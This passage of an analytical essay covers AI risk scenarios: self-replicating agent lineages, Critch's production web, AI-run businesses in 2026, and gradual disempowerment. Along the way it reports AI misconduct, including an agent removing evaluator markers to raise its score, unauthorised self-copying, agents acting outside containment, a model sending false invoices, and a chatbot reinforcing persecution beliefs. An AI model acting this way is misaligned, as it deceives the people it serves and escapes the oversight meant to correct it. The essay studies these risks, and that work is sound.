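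That may be true of a single conversation, but not of the selection process. Removing the evaluator's markers raised the agent's score, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine a higher score makes an agent more likely to become a parent. Users also keep the chatbots that seem helpful, and Hendrycks points out that merely appearing useful can be enough. Selection can therefore favour deception in systems that have no self to protect. Boudry's argument does support the more limited claim that such deception will usually serve the score and not some hidden plan for survival.

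Both sides support a ban on releasing self-copying agents, but they disagree about what would happen if someone released one anyway. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe, and notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. However, a fungal disease, chytridiomycosis, has contributed to the presumed extinction of about 90 amphibian species. A parasite that kills all its hosts also dies out, whereas AI systems would need people only while people ran the power stations and chip factories. Boudry's stronger argument is that defenders would have AI systems too, probably more of them and with more computers.

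### Which conditions already exist

The three basic conditions for evolution are already in place. Developers and hobbyists produce many altered models and agents, the copies keep the alterations, and some versions become far more popular than others. For now, it is mostly people who decide which versions spread. Evolution without human control would also need systems that can copy themselves and keep running without help.

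Müller and colleagues cite controlled studies in which AI systems have also copied themselves without permission. They add that this copying is not yet a result of evolution, though it makes the ecosystem scenario possible.

Staying in operation is harder, because a large model needs expensive chips and electricity, and someone will eventually notice the bill. The Brighter Side of News reports that the PNAS paper treats two thresholds as unresolved: self-maintenance, because people still provide it, and open-ended evolution, which deployment policy currently limits. Policy is a weaker barrier than inability, since one company or one criminal can ignore it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July acted outside the environment meant to contain them, but there is no documented case of AI agents reproducing in the open for many generations and passing on changes that helped them spread.

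### When an AI system could become a lineage

A regulator who wanted to prevent this would need to know which systems to worry about. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to use until someone makes it measurable. Most safety rules ask what a model can do. They want regulators to ask also, "Can this system become a lineage?" Their assessment would look for five properties:

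- The system can start new copies or instances of itself.
- Changes to its prompts, memories, tools, code or policies persist and pass to later versions.
- Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning, merging models or self-modification.
- Something selects among the variants, such as benchmarks, user engagement, sales or the ability to evade removal.
- The system has access to the outside world, for example through a web browser, cloud computers or robots.

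Developers of powerful agents would also have to record which prompts, memories and merged models went into each version. Agents would not be allowed to rent cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision. Every variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and developers would have to test in advance whether they could shut it down.

These are sensible precautions, but most are prohibitions, and the letter contains no numbers. The five properties also describe many ordinary products. A company's coding agent may start helper agents, remember what worked last time, write new tools and use the internet, while its developer keeps whichever version customers prefer. A threshold has to distinguish that agent from one that could spread without its developer.

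Epidemiologists have a number that could help. The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of new infections that each infection causes. For AI agents, it would be the average number of new working copies that each unauthorised copy makes before someone removes it. If *R* is above 1, the population tends to grow. If it is below 1, the outbreak dies out after an average total of

1/(1 − *R*)

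copies, including the first. At *R* = 0.5 that is 2 copies, and at *R* = 0.8 it is 5.

An outbreak that is dying out can still be dangerous if the copies vary, because each new copy is another chance for a change that pushes *R* above 1. A regulator would therefore want to keep *R* well below 1 and re-estimate it whenever models improve. Researchers could measure parts of it in a sealed network by recording how often an agent obtains a computer, installs a copy and keeps it running. They would find it harder to estimate how quickly the owners of real computers would notice a copy. Rana and Singh's signatures would lower *R* by letting a computer refuse to run an agent without a valid signature, but only on computers whose owners had set them up to check.

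## The production web: companies that run without people

Companies will pay to install AI systems, so the systems can spread through the economy without secretly copying themselves. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines this spread ending in human extinction. No company or AI system in the scenario sets out to kill anyone. Companies automate to keep up with competitors, start trading mainly with one another, and eventually use up the resources people need to live.

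### From management software to extinction

The scenario begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning, and competing technology companies turn it into management software. The software reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that it can direct their staff and settle disputes without them. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including chief executives. Companies that don't adopt it begin to lose business.

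The most automated companies also negotiate fastest, so they increasingly deal with each other. Together, automated mines, builders, utilities and factories can make almost anything. This network, which Critch calls the production web, eventually needs nothing from companies outside it. One company in the web develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most companies in the web have replaced all their human workers, who leave with very generous payouts.

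People benefit from this for a while. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to bring a case against the companies, since competition law is mainly concerned with harm to consumers. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they would need for an audit. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content.

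By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the factories, which are also well defended. The companies no longer need to please anyone. Their production gradually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need and machines do not.

The early steps are easy to believe, because companies already buy software that cuts costs and prefer suppliers who answer quickly. For the last steps, Critch has to explain why companies would keep producing after they stopped serving the people and governments who ultimately pay for most production today.

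### Agent-agnostic processes

Critch retells the story with different details, but people die out in every version. In a second version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing. Some countries relax their rules to attract automated firms and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. In the fastest version, software organisations trade in a new digital currency, and in the second year three of them begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

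All the versions involve competitive pressure to produce. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because it continues whichever agents fill its roles. An everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The group still arrives even if different people lead at different points.

One can test for such a process by removing or replacing any one participant and checking whether the outcome stays the same. The production web passes this test because if a careful company refuses to automate, a less careful one will take its customers. Critch describes the pressure as a control loop that removes slow producers and rewards fast ones, regardless of how the automation began. In Flint's terms, one company's refusal is a disturbance that the system recovers from.

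Wars can pass the test too. Critch imagines two countries that each promise to annihilate the other if attacked. In one version a computer launches the retaliation automatically, and in the other human officers launch it under standing orders. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions, because the officers receive the same false information as the computer and follow the same instructions.

Critch thinks that correcting or shutting down one AI system or company may be harder than changing the conditions under which all of them compete, and may not prevent the outcome anyway. However, a process that can survive the loss of almost any participant may still depend on a few. If one manufacturer supplied most of the chips that automated companies ran on, a government that controlled the manufacturer could slow all of those companies down.

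### How a small disadvantage adds up

Suppose that companies with humans in charge and companies run entirely by AI each have half of a market. Human managers cost more and take longer to decide, so the ratio of the human-run companies' sales to the others' falls by 5% each period. After *n* periods, the human-run companies' share of the market is

0.95ⁿ/(1 + 0.95ⁿ).

The share under human control falls to 26% after 20 periods, 11% after 40 and about 4% after 60. If each period is three months, this decline takes 15 years. It follows the replicator equation, with human control as the variant that selection removes.

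How quickly human-run companies lose market share depends heavily on the size of their disadvantage. If the ratio fell by 0.5% per period, they would still have about 43% of the market after 60 periods and would take more than 600 periods, or about 150 years, to fall to 4%.

The calculation also assumes no regulation, that customers don't care who runs a company, and that companies don't collude. A law that required a human to approve every loan would slow all lenders equally, so no lender would lose market share by obeying it. Some customers would pay extra for a human-run nursery or restaurant, and a large enough premium would cancel the disadvantage. Companies could also agree to keep humans in charge, though that might count as a cartel under competition law.

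Another assumption is that human-run companies never hand control to AI. In practice, many would do so long before their share fell to 4%. Those companies would survive, but human control would disappear faster than the formula predicts.

Human-run companies' sales can also grow while their market share falls. If the whole market grew twelvefold over the 60 periods, these companies would end up selling slightly more than at the start. So losing the competition doesn't have to leave people poorer, let alone dead. In Critch's story they die because the automated companies take resources that people can't do without.

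### Would companies destroy their own shareholders?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Critch's post that competition explains how much companies produce but not what happens to the proceeds. A company whose AI does what its shareholders want can automate completely, trade with other automated companies and invest as efficiently as any of them, then give the shareholders what it has earned. Its AI chief executive would warn the board well before food or oxygen ran short, and if they did, it would work as hard to secure them for the shareholders as other companies worked to secure electricity. The story can end as it does only if the AI systems have stopped doing what their owners want, which is a failure of alignment as well as a failure to restrain competition.

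Christiano also thinks that looking after people costs too little to decide who wins. He imagines an economy in which the average owner reinvests 99% of income, while one owner reinvests only 95% and spends the rest on living well. He estimates that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the second owner's share will have fallen by only about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income reinvested, the loss is smaller, about a third. This effect is far weaker than losing 5% every period, and the difference is central to the argument. A rich economy can easily feed people, but a company that waits for their approval could fall far behind rivals that act in seconds.

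Critch's answer relies on the time lost to human oversight. In his version, the AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to run the company without them. The AI warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer all the companies to stop doing this, but none will stop alone, and competition law makes it harder for them to agree to stop together. Each AI system stays aligned enough that its company keeps using it, but the economy as a whole serves people less and less.

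Critch therefore treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns against rounding "almost aligned" up to "aligned". He points out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The comparison exaggerates the danger because it treats every error as permanent. An AI manager that makes a million decisions and gets 99.99% of them right makes about 100 mistakes, and the company can correct many of them.

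Christiano replied that an AI system that keeps its owners happy day to day while moving further from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment. His disagreement with Critch may therefore be partly about what "misalignment" means. They also disagree about what to work on. Christiano thinks the easiest way to prevent such outcomes is to make each AI system reliably do what its owner wants. Critch expects companies to settle for systems just reliable enough to beat the competition, and wants more research on how companies and countries could reach agreements. Rohin Shah thought the story requires both unreliable AI systems and a failure to reach agreements, so fixing either would make it implausible, and Critch agreed.

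Carl Shulman argued that governments would have both the power and the motive to intervene. A few large states have authority over most of the important companies, and they have regulated firms for much less serious reasons than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would know what was coming and have every reason to stop it. Critch was less confident. In 2021 he put the chance that a race between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single AI power at no more than about 3%. These are personal guesses, but they depart far from the usual story, in which a single AI taking over is the main danger.

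Christiano repeatedly asked which decision, by which company, would be the one that harmed its owners. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert), who helped Critch develop the idea, thinks this is the wrong question. By "agent-agnostic" he means that roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the outcome better than the particular agents who fill them. He would instead ask whether the market has monopolies, whether companies have captured their regulators, and whether workers have unions. Gilbert considers particular kinds of market failure the most likely route to disaster, and suggests that they may call for new grounds for antitrust action against AI companies. But Critch complains that competition law stops boards from agreeing to slow down, so to address both concerns a regulator would have to break up some kinds of cooperation and permit others.

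Gilbert's point explains why replacing one bad company might not help, but it doesn't answer Christiano's objection. Market structure affects people only through what companies do, and a company that obeyed its shareholders would not knowingly starve them. However, this objection applies only to shareholders. An AI system perfectly aligned with them has no particular reason to feed people who own no shares and whose work it has replaced, so those people would have to rely on taxes, charity or the law.

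### Businesses run by AI in 2026

In Critch's story, AI-run companies outcompete the others. So far, most of the real ones have struggled to make any money.

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses, let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first version lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), newer models and better tools largely eliminated the loss-making weeks. Requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before promising anything also helped.

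Adding an AI chief executive helped little. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the chief executive ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. Both agents were ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids this. People still had to stack the shelves and rescue the agents from bad deals.

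Andon Labs has since opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent acts as chief executive, other agents handle purchasing, customers and deliveries, and humans do the physical work but make no decisions. The shop is less independent than this suggests. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that in August its AI manager, Luna, recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote.

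By September the shop had $60,000 left of its original $100,000, and its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays these figures from SFGate and quotes a clerk who told *IEEE Spectrum*, "It's almost like I'm running the store". The clerk sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check the back room, because going there would leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. He still calls it a decent manager and praises its flexibility when staff need time off.

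The café's agent, Mona, was good at setting up the business. It arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. Then it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs' explanation is that the model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so it forgets earlier orders (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

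In its first few weeks, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, much of it on one-time setup costs (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that in November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and its AI bill often matched or exceeded the day's revenue. Setup costs can't explain those results. Cheaper AI would reduce the bill but would not bring in customers.

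The start-up Bottleneck Labs gave its agents much less guidance. For *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), it gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing and sent 2,797 spam emails. One model, Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Most of the agents chose to sleep more than half the time. In the company's earlier test, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent started with an existing phone app. In 24 hours it increased the app's users from 61 to 66 and brought in no new revenue.

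Few human founders would earn much in three days either, so the lack of revenue isn't very informative. The invoices are more worrying. No competitor forced Qwen to send them, and no sensible owner would want it to, so sending them was the ordinary misalignment that Christiano thinks the production web requires.

The best recent results come from a company that bought businesses that already had customers. In July, PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) described Skyfall AI's plan to buy a company and give an AI system the authority to double its revenue. By November the system was running three businesses. Stanciuc's *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (2026) reports that one had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, while another was 3% below its level at purchase. The first of these beat the target, but the figures measure revenue rather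 than profit, and three businesses are too few to support a general conclusion.

Large firms tend to automate particular functions and leave people in charge of the whole, with widely varying results. AI now writes most of Anthropic's code, and pricing software sets prices at many petrol stations. But Starbucks scrapped an AI tool for tracking its stock after installing it nationwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale*).

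None of these trials compares an AI-run business with a similar human-run one, and many new cafés fail under human managers. Still, replacing managers with AI does not seem to have given these companies an advantage, so for now human-run firms would probably win more market share. Critch's first step, in which software takes over jobs inside companies that people still control, is much further along than the later ones.

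More trials are coming. In September Andon Labs opened a waiting list for people who want to hand their businesses over to Pion, an agent it designed to run any company by itself. Competition would eventually eliminate companies that order too many gloves, but it would do less to eliminate one that sent false invoices if enough people paid them.

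## Gradual disempowerment: losing influence as AI replaces human work

Critch's scenario ends with automated companies using up things that people need to live. People could also lose their influence while still fed and housed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could gradually lose their say over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over the work they were needed for. This could happen without any AI system seeking power and without a sudden improvement in AI.

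### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts from an explanation of why modern societies treat most of their members fairly well. Laws and elections are part of the reason, but so is need. A government depends on its citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff its offices, and a company depends on people to do its work and buy its products. The argument has five premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they can't function without people's work, taxes, attention and consent.
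2. AI will become a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost all of these roles.
3. Competition will push companies, governments and media to use the substitute, and those that refuse will lose ground to those that don't.
4. An institution that no longer needs people will have less reason to serve them, and laws, votes and property rights will not fully make up for this.
5. Losing influence in one area will make it harder for people to defend their influence in the others.

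If all five are true, people will eventually lose most of their influence, even if nobody set out to take it from them.

How bad this would be depends on whether people could reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to regain their influence. A town council that lets software plan its bus routes has given up very little if it can overrule the software next month, but more if nobody on the staff remembers how to plan a route.

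The paper predicts that AI will be able to replace people almost everywhere, but gives no probability or date. Raymond Douglas, one of its two lead authors, said in an interview with Woodhouse in *The Slow Way* that if AI becomes capable enough, "there won't be anything that only humans can do". So far, AI has replaced a lot of human work in programming and very little in running a café. Co-author David Duvenaud told Wilbin in August 2025 that he put the chance of "doom", the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80% by 2100. This is one person's estimate, and nobody has the data to calculate such a figure. Duvenaud also argued that humans could lose control of the future even if AI systems faithfully do what their operators want.

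### Wages and spending

Most people influence the economy by working and by spending what they earn. Workers can strike, resign or refuse to do something harmful, and companies make what customers will pay for. If AI does the work, people lose their bargaining power and then much of their income, so production shifts towards whatever the remaining buyers want.

People could become richer even as they lose influence. Suppose workers receive 53% of a country's income, and automation cuts their share to 10% while the economy grows tenfold. Their total income nearly doubles, from 0.53 to 1.0 times the size of the original economy. But nine tenths of all income now goes to others, who can outbid workers for anything in limited supply, such as city land or a politician's time.

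In the United States, labour's share of income is at its lowest since records began in 1947. Workers received 52.7% of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026), down from 53.8% a year earlier (Fortune, 2026). Over the year, output per hour rose by 2.4%, while hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation.

The fall in US workers' share of national income is what the argument predicts, but most of it came too early for AI to have caused it. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts the share at 63.9% in early 2000. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows it mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, so well over half of the fall had happened more than a decade before ChatGPT came out. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth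 of very profitable firms that employ few people.

The drop of 1.1 percentage points over the past year is more recent but also small. Revisions can be a sizeable fraction of that, since the figure for the first quarter of 2026 went from 54.1% to 53.7% within weeks. If the share kept falling by 1.1 points a year, it would take nearly forty years to reach 10%. AI could speed this up greatly, but the data so far don't show that it has. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) lists early effects of AI as only one possible reason why businesses are producing more with about the same amount of labour.

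The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no effect of AI on total employment. Other studies found falling demand for young workers in occupations that AI can do, and one British study found that the firms most exposed to AI had slowed their hiring, especially of junior staff. Companies may be keeping their current staff but using AI instead of hiring new people, which would take a long time to show up in total employment.

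### Decisions at work

People can keep their jobs and still lose influence if software makes the decisions. AI use at work is already common. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) cites a survey in which about 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, and a census survey in which 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI around the end of that year. These figures include minor uses, such as editing an email, so they are weak evidence of whether people or software make the decisions.

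Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied more than 20 companies for a report published in April 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), workers in the cases examined spent more time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand, with no consistent change in the skills they needed.

A supervisor's real influence depends on how much attention each decision gets. Someone who spends a minute on each of 300 approval requests a day needs five hours. In a position paper from August 2026, also described by EconoTimes, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi warn that people who constantly have to approve an AI agent's actions may stop paying attention, and that long reliance on automation may erode the skills they need to notice mistakes. Airline pilots have a similar problem, so many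 airlines encourage them to fly by hand sometimes.

The most relevant evidence would be how often people overrule AI in important decisions and whether this is becoming rarer, but no one appears to have measured it. Without that evidence, we can't tell whether people who move into supervising AI are gaining influence or starting to lose it.

### Culture and chatbots

Cultural stories, beliefs and customs have always depended on people to create, choose and repeat them, so a custom that killed everyone who adopted it would not have lasted long. This protection was weak, since people also passed on blood feuds and foot-binding. Kulveit and colleagues think even this protection will fail if AI writes the stories, recommends them and keeps people company. Ideas could then spread because they hold attention or suit the companies that run the AI, even if they don't benefit the people who absorb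 them.

The best evidence on how people rely on chatbots comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude without reading them individually. They looked for conversations that could harm users by leaving them with false beliefs, making value judgements for them, or leading them to act against their own values. Losing a skill doesn't count as harm by itself, because a driver who can't navigate by the stars but has satnav is no less able to get where they want to go.

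Severe cases were rare. Even the most common kind, which could seriously distort a user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though rates were much higher when people discussed relationships or their way of life. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote every message in a romance and told users when to send each one, and they came back after each reply for the next instruction. A few later regretted sending such messages, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

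Even very low rates can affect many people, because ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users when the study came out. If each had one conversation a week and one in 10,000 went badly wrong, that would be 80,000 a week. But the study mostly measures the potential for harm, since researchers usually can't see what users did afterwards. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That trend comes only from conversations that users chose to rate, so it may partly reflect a change in who gives ratings.

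Users gave a thumbs-up to the potentially disempowering conversations more often than to the average conversation, which may be the more important finding. A company that trains its model on user approval could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse, just as selecting for engagement can produce flattery.

None of this shows that a culture has stopped serving its people. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this could happen because people working with AI may outcompete people working alone. If AI also distorts what its users want to say, more and more published work will reflect values that nobody holds.

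*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and calls culture the entry point for the whole process, because culture is where people form the values they later use to govern the economy and the state. It cites social media as proof that recommendation algorithms can radicalise politics and shift elections, but the evidence for that is mixed. During the 2020 US election, researchers replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months, and the users' political attitudes did not measurably change. An experiment on individuals can't detect changes that affect everyone at once, but this result still makes the confident version of the claim hard to accept.

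### A state funded by taxes on AI profits

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits instead of its citizens' labour. Such a state would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. At present, a government that lets its people become sick, ignorant or rebellious will soon collect less tax, but one funded by taxes on AI could neglect schools and still have enough revenue.

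Protest would also lose much of its force. If a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's wages and spending and the rest from AI companies, a protest in which half the population stops working and buying would cut its revenue by 40%. If people supplied only 5% of the revenue, the same protest would cut it by 2.5%. Governments have also needed soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. An automated security force would remove that check, and AI could watch for unrest and influence opinion before a crowd formed.

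The idea that states share power with people they need or fear has some historical support. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that Western elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century largely to prevent revolution.

Oil states are a partial test of the idea, because oil income also frees a government from taxing its people. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes this comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and spend a lot of their oil money on their citizens. These two countries fit the argument better than the paper suggests, because their governments keep people comfortable without giving them much power.

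Norway is an exception to this comparison, because it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that coming to rely on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. A state with strong democratic institutions may keep them when its sources of revenue change. Oil states also still need people as soldiers, police and civil servants, so we can't learn from them what happens when a state needs people for almost nothing.

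No country is close to that position. In the 2024 financial year, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of US federal revenue, and corporate income tax about 11%. There is no evidence yet that any government has become less responsive to its citizens because AI reduced its need for them.

### How each loss causes others

People who lose influence in one area normally use another to get it back. Workers whose wages fall can vote for higher taxes on their employers, and citizens with a bad government can refuse to work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken all these remedies at the same time. Companies that profit from automation will have more money to spend on lobbying and public relations. Friendlier laws will then let them automate more, and people who spend their days with AI will find this normal. The paper compares this with the tobacco industry, which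 used its profits to influence both politics and culture for decades.

Feedback of this kind doesn't always run out of control. Suppose each point of economic influence that people lose costs them *a* points of political influence, and each point of political influence they lose costs them *b* more points of economic influence. An initial economic loss of one point then grows to a total of

1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + … = 1/(1 − *ab*).

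If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the total loss is 1.33 points, so the feedback adds a third to the original loss. If both are 0.9, the total is 5.3 points. If *ab* reaches 1, each round of losses is at least as large as the one before, and the losses continue until people have no influence left.

Nobody has measured *a* or *b*. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives good reasons to think that both are above zero, but its conclusion holds only if they are large or the original loss is very large by itself. One of them could also be negative. If people who lose income become more politically active, *a* might be −0.5. With *b* still at 0.5, the total loss would be 0.8 points, less than the original loss.

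### Jedlička's objection

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the scenario leaves out negative feedback of this kind. He accepts that the loops in the paper are possible but objects that they all make matters worse, as though society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He makes the same objection to Atoosa Kasirzadeh's related account of accumulating risks.

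People have often fought back against new machines. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, smashed the machines that threatened their livelihoods, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots that began in 1830. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. Jedlička points out that AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He also thinks different outcomes in different countries are more likely than a single worldwide loss of human influence, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over its companies.

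His main idea is that people may react to powerful AI before it arrives. He calls it a "social singularity" when these reactions become strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. A prediction that AI will take over society could then lead people to prevent it.

There are signs of such a reaction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September, after a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon spread widely and millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published in October, found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

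In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Investors' worries about the Democrats' midterm victory contributed to November's fall in AI shares.

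This evidence supports Jedlička on the narrow point that people aren't passive, but it doesn't yet show that resistance will work. The bill has not become law, and by November Casar's priority was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. People can also tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without giving anything up, and many who think so use it at work because their colleagues do.

The resistance is also aimed mostly at a different danger, an AI takeover. A ban on superintelligence might prevent that, but it would still let an insurer replace its claims department with the models it already has. The broader version of the ban, which includes a pause and a list of precursor traits, could slow gradual disempowerment as a side effect. Few people are campaigning against gradual disempowerment itself, though it is becoming better known. In October, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've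 never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026) introduced it to a general audience.

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether humans would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer "Not necessarily", because the pressures in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. They also expect AI to help governments contain a revolt. Jedlička rightly replies that this covers open conflict only in passing, but his own examples have a weakness. Screenwriters could win their 2023 strike because the studios still needed scripts. If the argument is right that AI will remove this need, a similar strike in 2045 may fail.

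Resistance is therefore likely to work best early, while employers and governments still depend on people. The older cases suggest that even people with little power can succeed. The Luddites lost after the government sent in thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The farm labourers were also harshly punished, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that their machine-breaking movement was the most effective of the century, because threshing machines did not return on the old scale.

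Jedlička admits that a government could crush an uprising and make its position permanent, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for years before unrest interrupted them. He identifies more possible futures, but he doesn't say how likely any of them is.

### Votes and shares

A more common objection is that people will keep legal control even if nobody needs their labour, because citizens will still have votes and shareholders will still own the companies. The best example is pensioners, who do little paid work but on whom democratic governments spend heavily because they vote in large numbers. Small children can't vote or strike, yet most rich countries educate them and protect them from cruelty.

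States protect pensioners and children who do no paid work, which is a strong argument against the idea that states serve only people who are useful to them. But pensioners and children live among working adults who care about them and expect to grow old themselves. Their rights also depend on judges, officials and police officers who carry out the law. Today, a president who ignored an election would need thousands of people to go along with it. If AI systems did those jobs, voters would have to trust whoever controlled the systems to respect the result.

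Ownership has a similar problem. Shareholders can dismiss a chief executive, but in Critch's story the board told the company's AI to stop consulting board members because the meetings were slowing the company down. The board still had its legal power but no longer knew enough to use it. Even perfect protection for shareholders would also do little for most people, because the wealthiest tenth of American households own about nine tenths of household-held shares.

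AI systems that reliably served their users would help with much of this, because they could explain a proposed law or warn a board that its company was drifting. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a sympathetic response to the paper, treats making AI reliable as only the first phase. In the second, humans have to keep control while AI surpasses them at almost everything. An honest AI adviser can tell people they are losing influence, but companies will still face competitors that automate faster.

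### Fewer people running larger organisations

The economist Roger Myerson expects a different distribution of power without assuming that AI can replace everybody. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he divides workers into two groups that became visible during the Covid-19 pandemic. "Networkers" could work from home because they receive information online, apply what they know, and send out new information to guide others. "Caretakers", such as nurses and builders, had to go out to work because they look after people and things in a particular place.

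Generative AI mainly threatens the networkers, whose work already consists of digital inputs and outputs on which developers can train a model. Earlier inventions had the opposite effect. Motors replaced muscle, and the telegraph and telephone made human minds more useful by bringing them more information. Large organisations then hired millions of educated people to handle that information, and Myerson suggests that this literate middle class may have helped democracy spread. If AI handles the information instead, administration will cost less, and a few people will be able to direct much larger organisations.

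Hayek argued for leaving decisions to people on the spot because they know things that head office doesn't, such as which machine is idle or which ship is half-empty. This argument becomes weaker if sensors and AI systems can report such facts instantly and act on them, because head office then has less reason to rely on those people.

Myerson also explains why companies may invest too little in people. An employee who learns a valuable skill can leave for a competitor or demand higher pay, whereas an AI system can't demand more pay. Young people also have less reason to pay for an education if employers will pay less for intelligence. He therefore suggests taxing AI to subsidise human education, especially in places where so many jobs have disappeared that children grow up without seeing adults at work. He also wants to protect democracy by strengthening its local foundations, so that power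 doesn't all become centralised.

His account is more plausible for the next few years than the full version of gradual disempowerment, because it needs AI to replace only office work. It is also less bleak, because a state that still depends on nurses, builders and soldiers can't ignore them, and a shortage of such workers would strengthen their position. But displaced office workers would compete for the same jobs and push wages down, and capable robots would eventually threaten the caretakers too. The link between office work and democracy is only a suggestion, and German democracy collapsed in 1933 even though the country had plenty of educated clerks.

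### What people could do about it

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of measures and don't claim that any of them would be enough.

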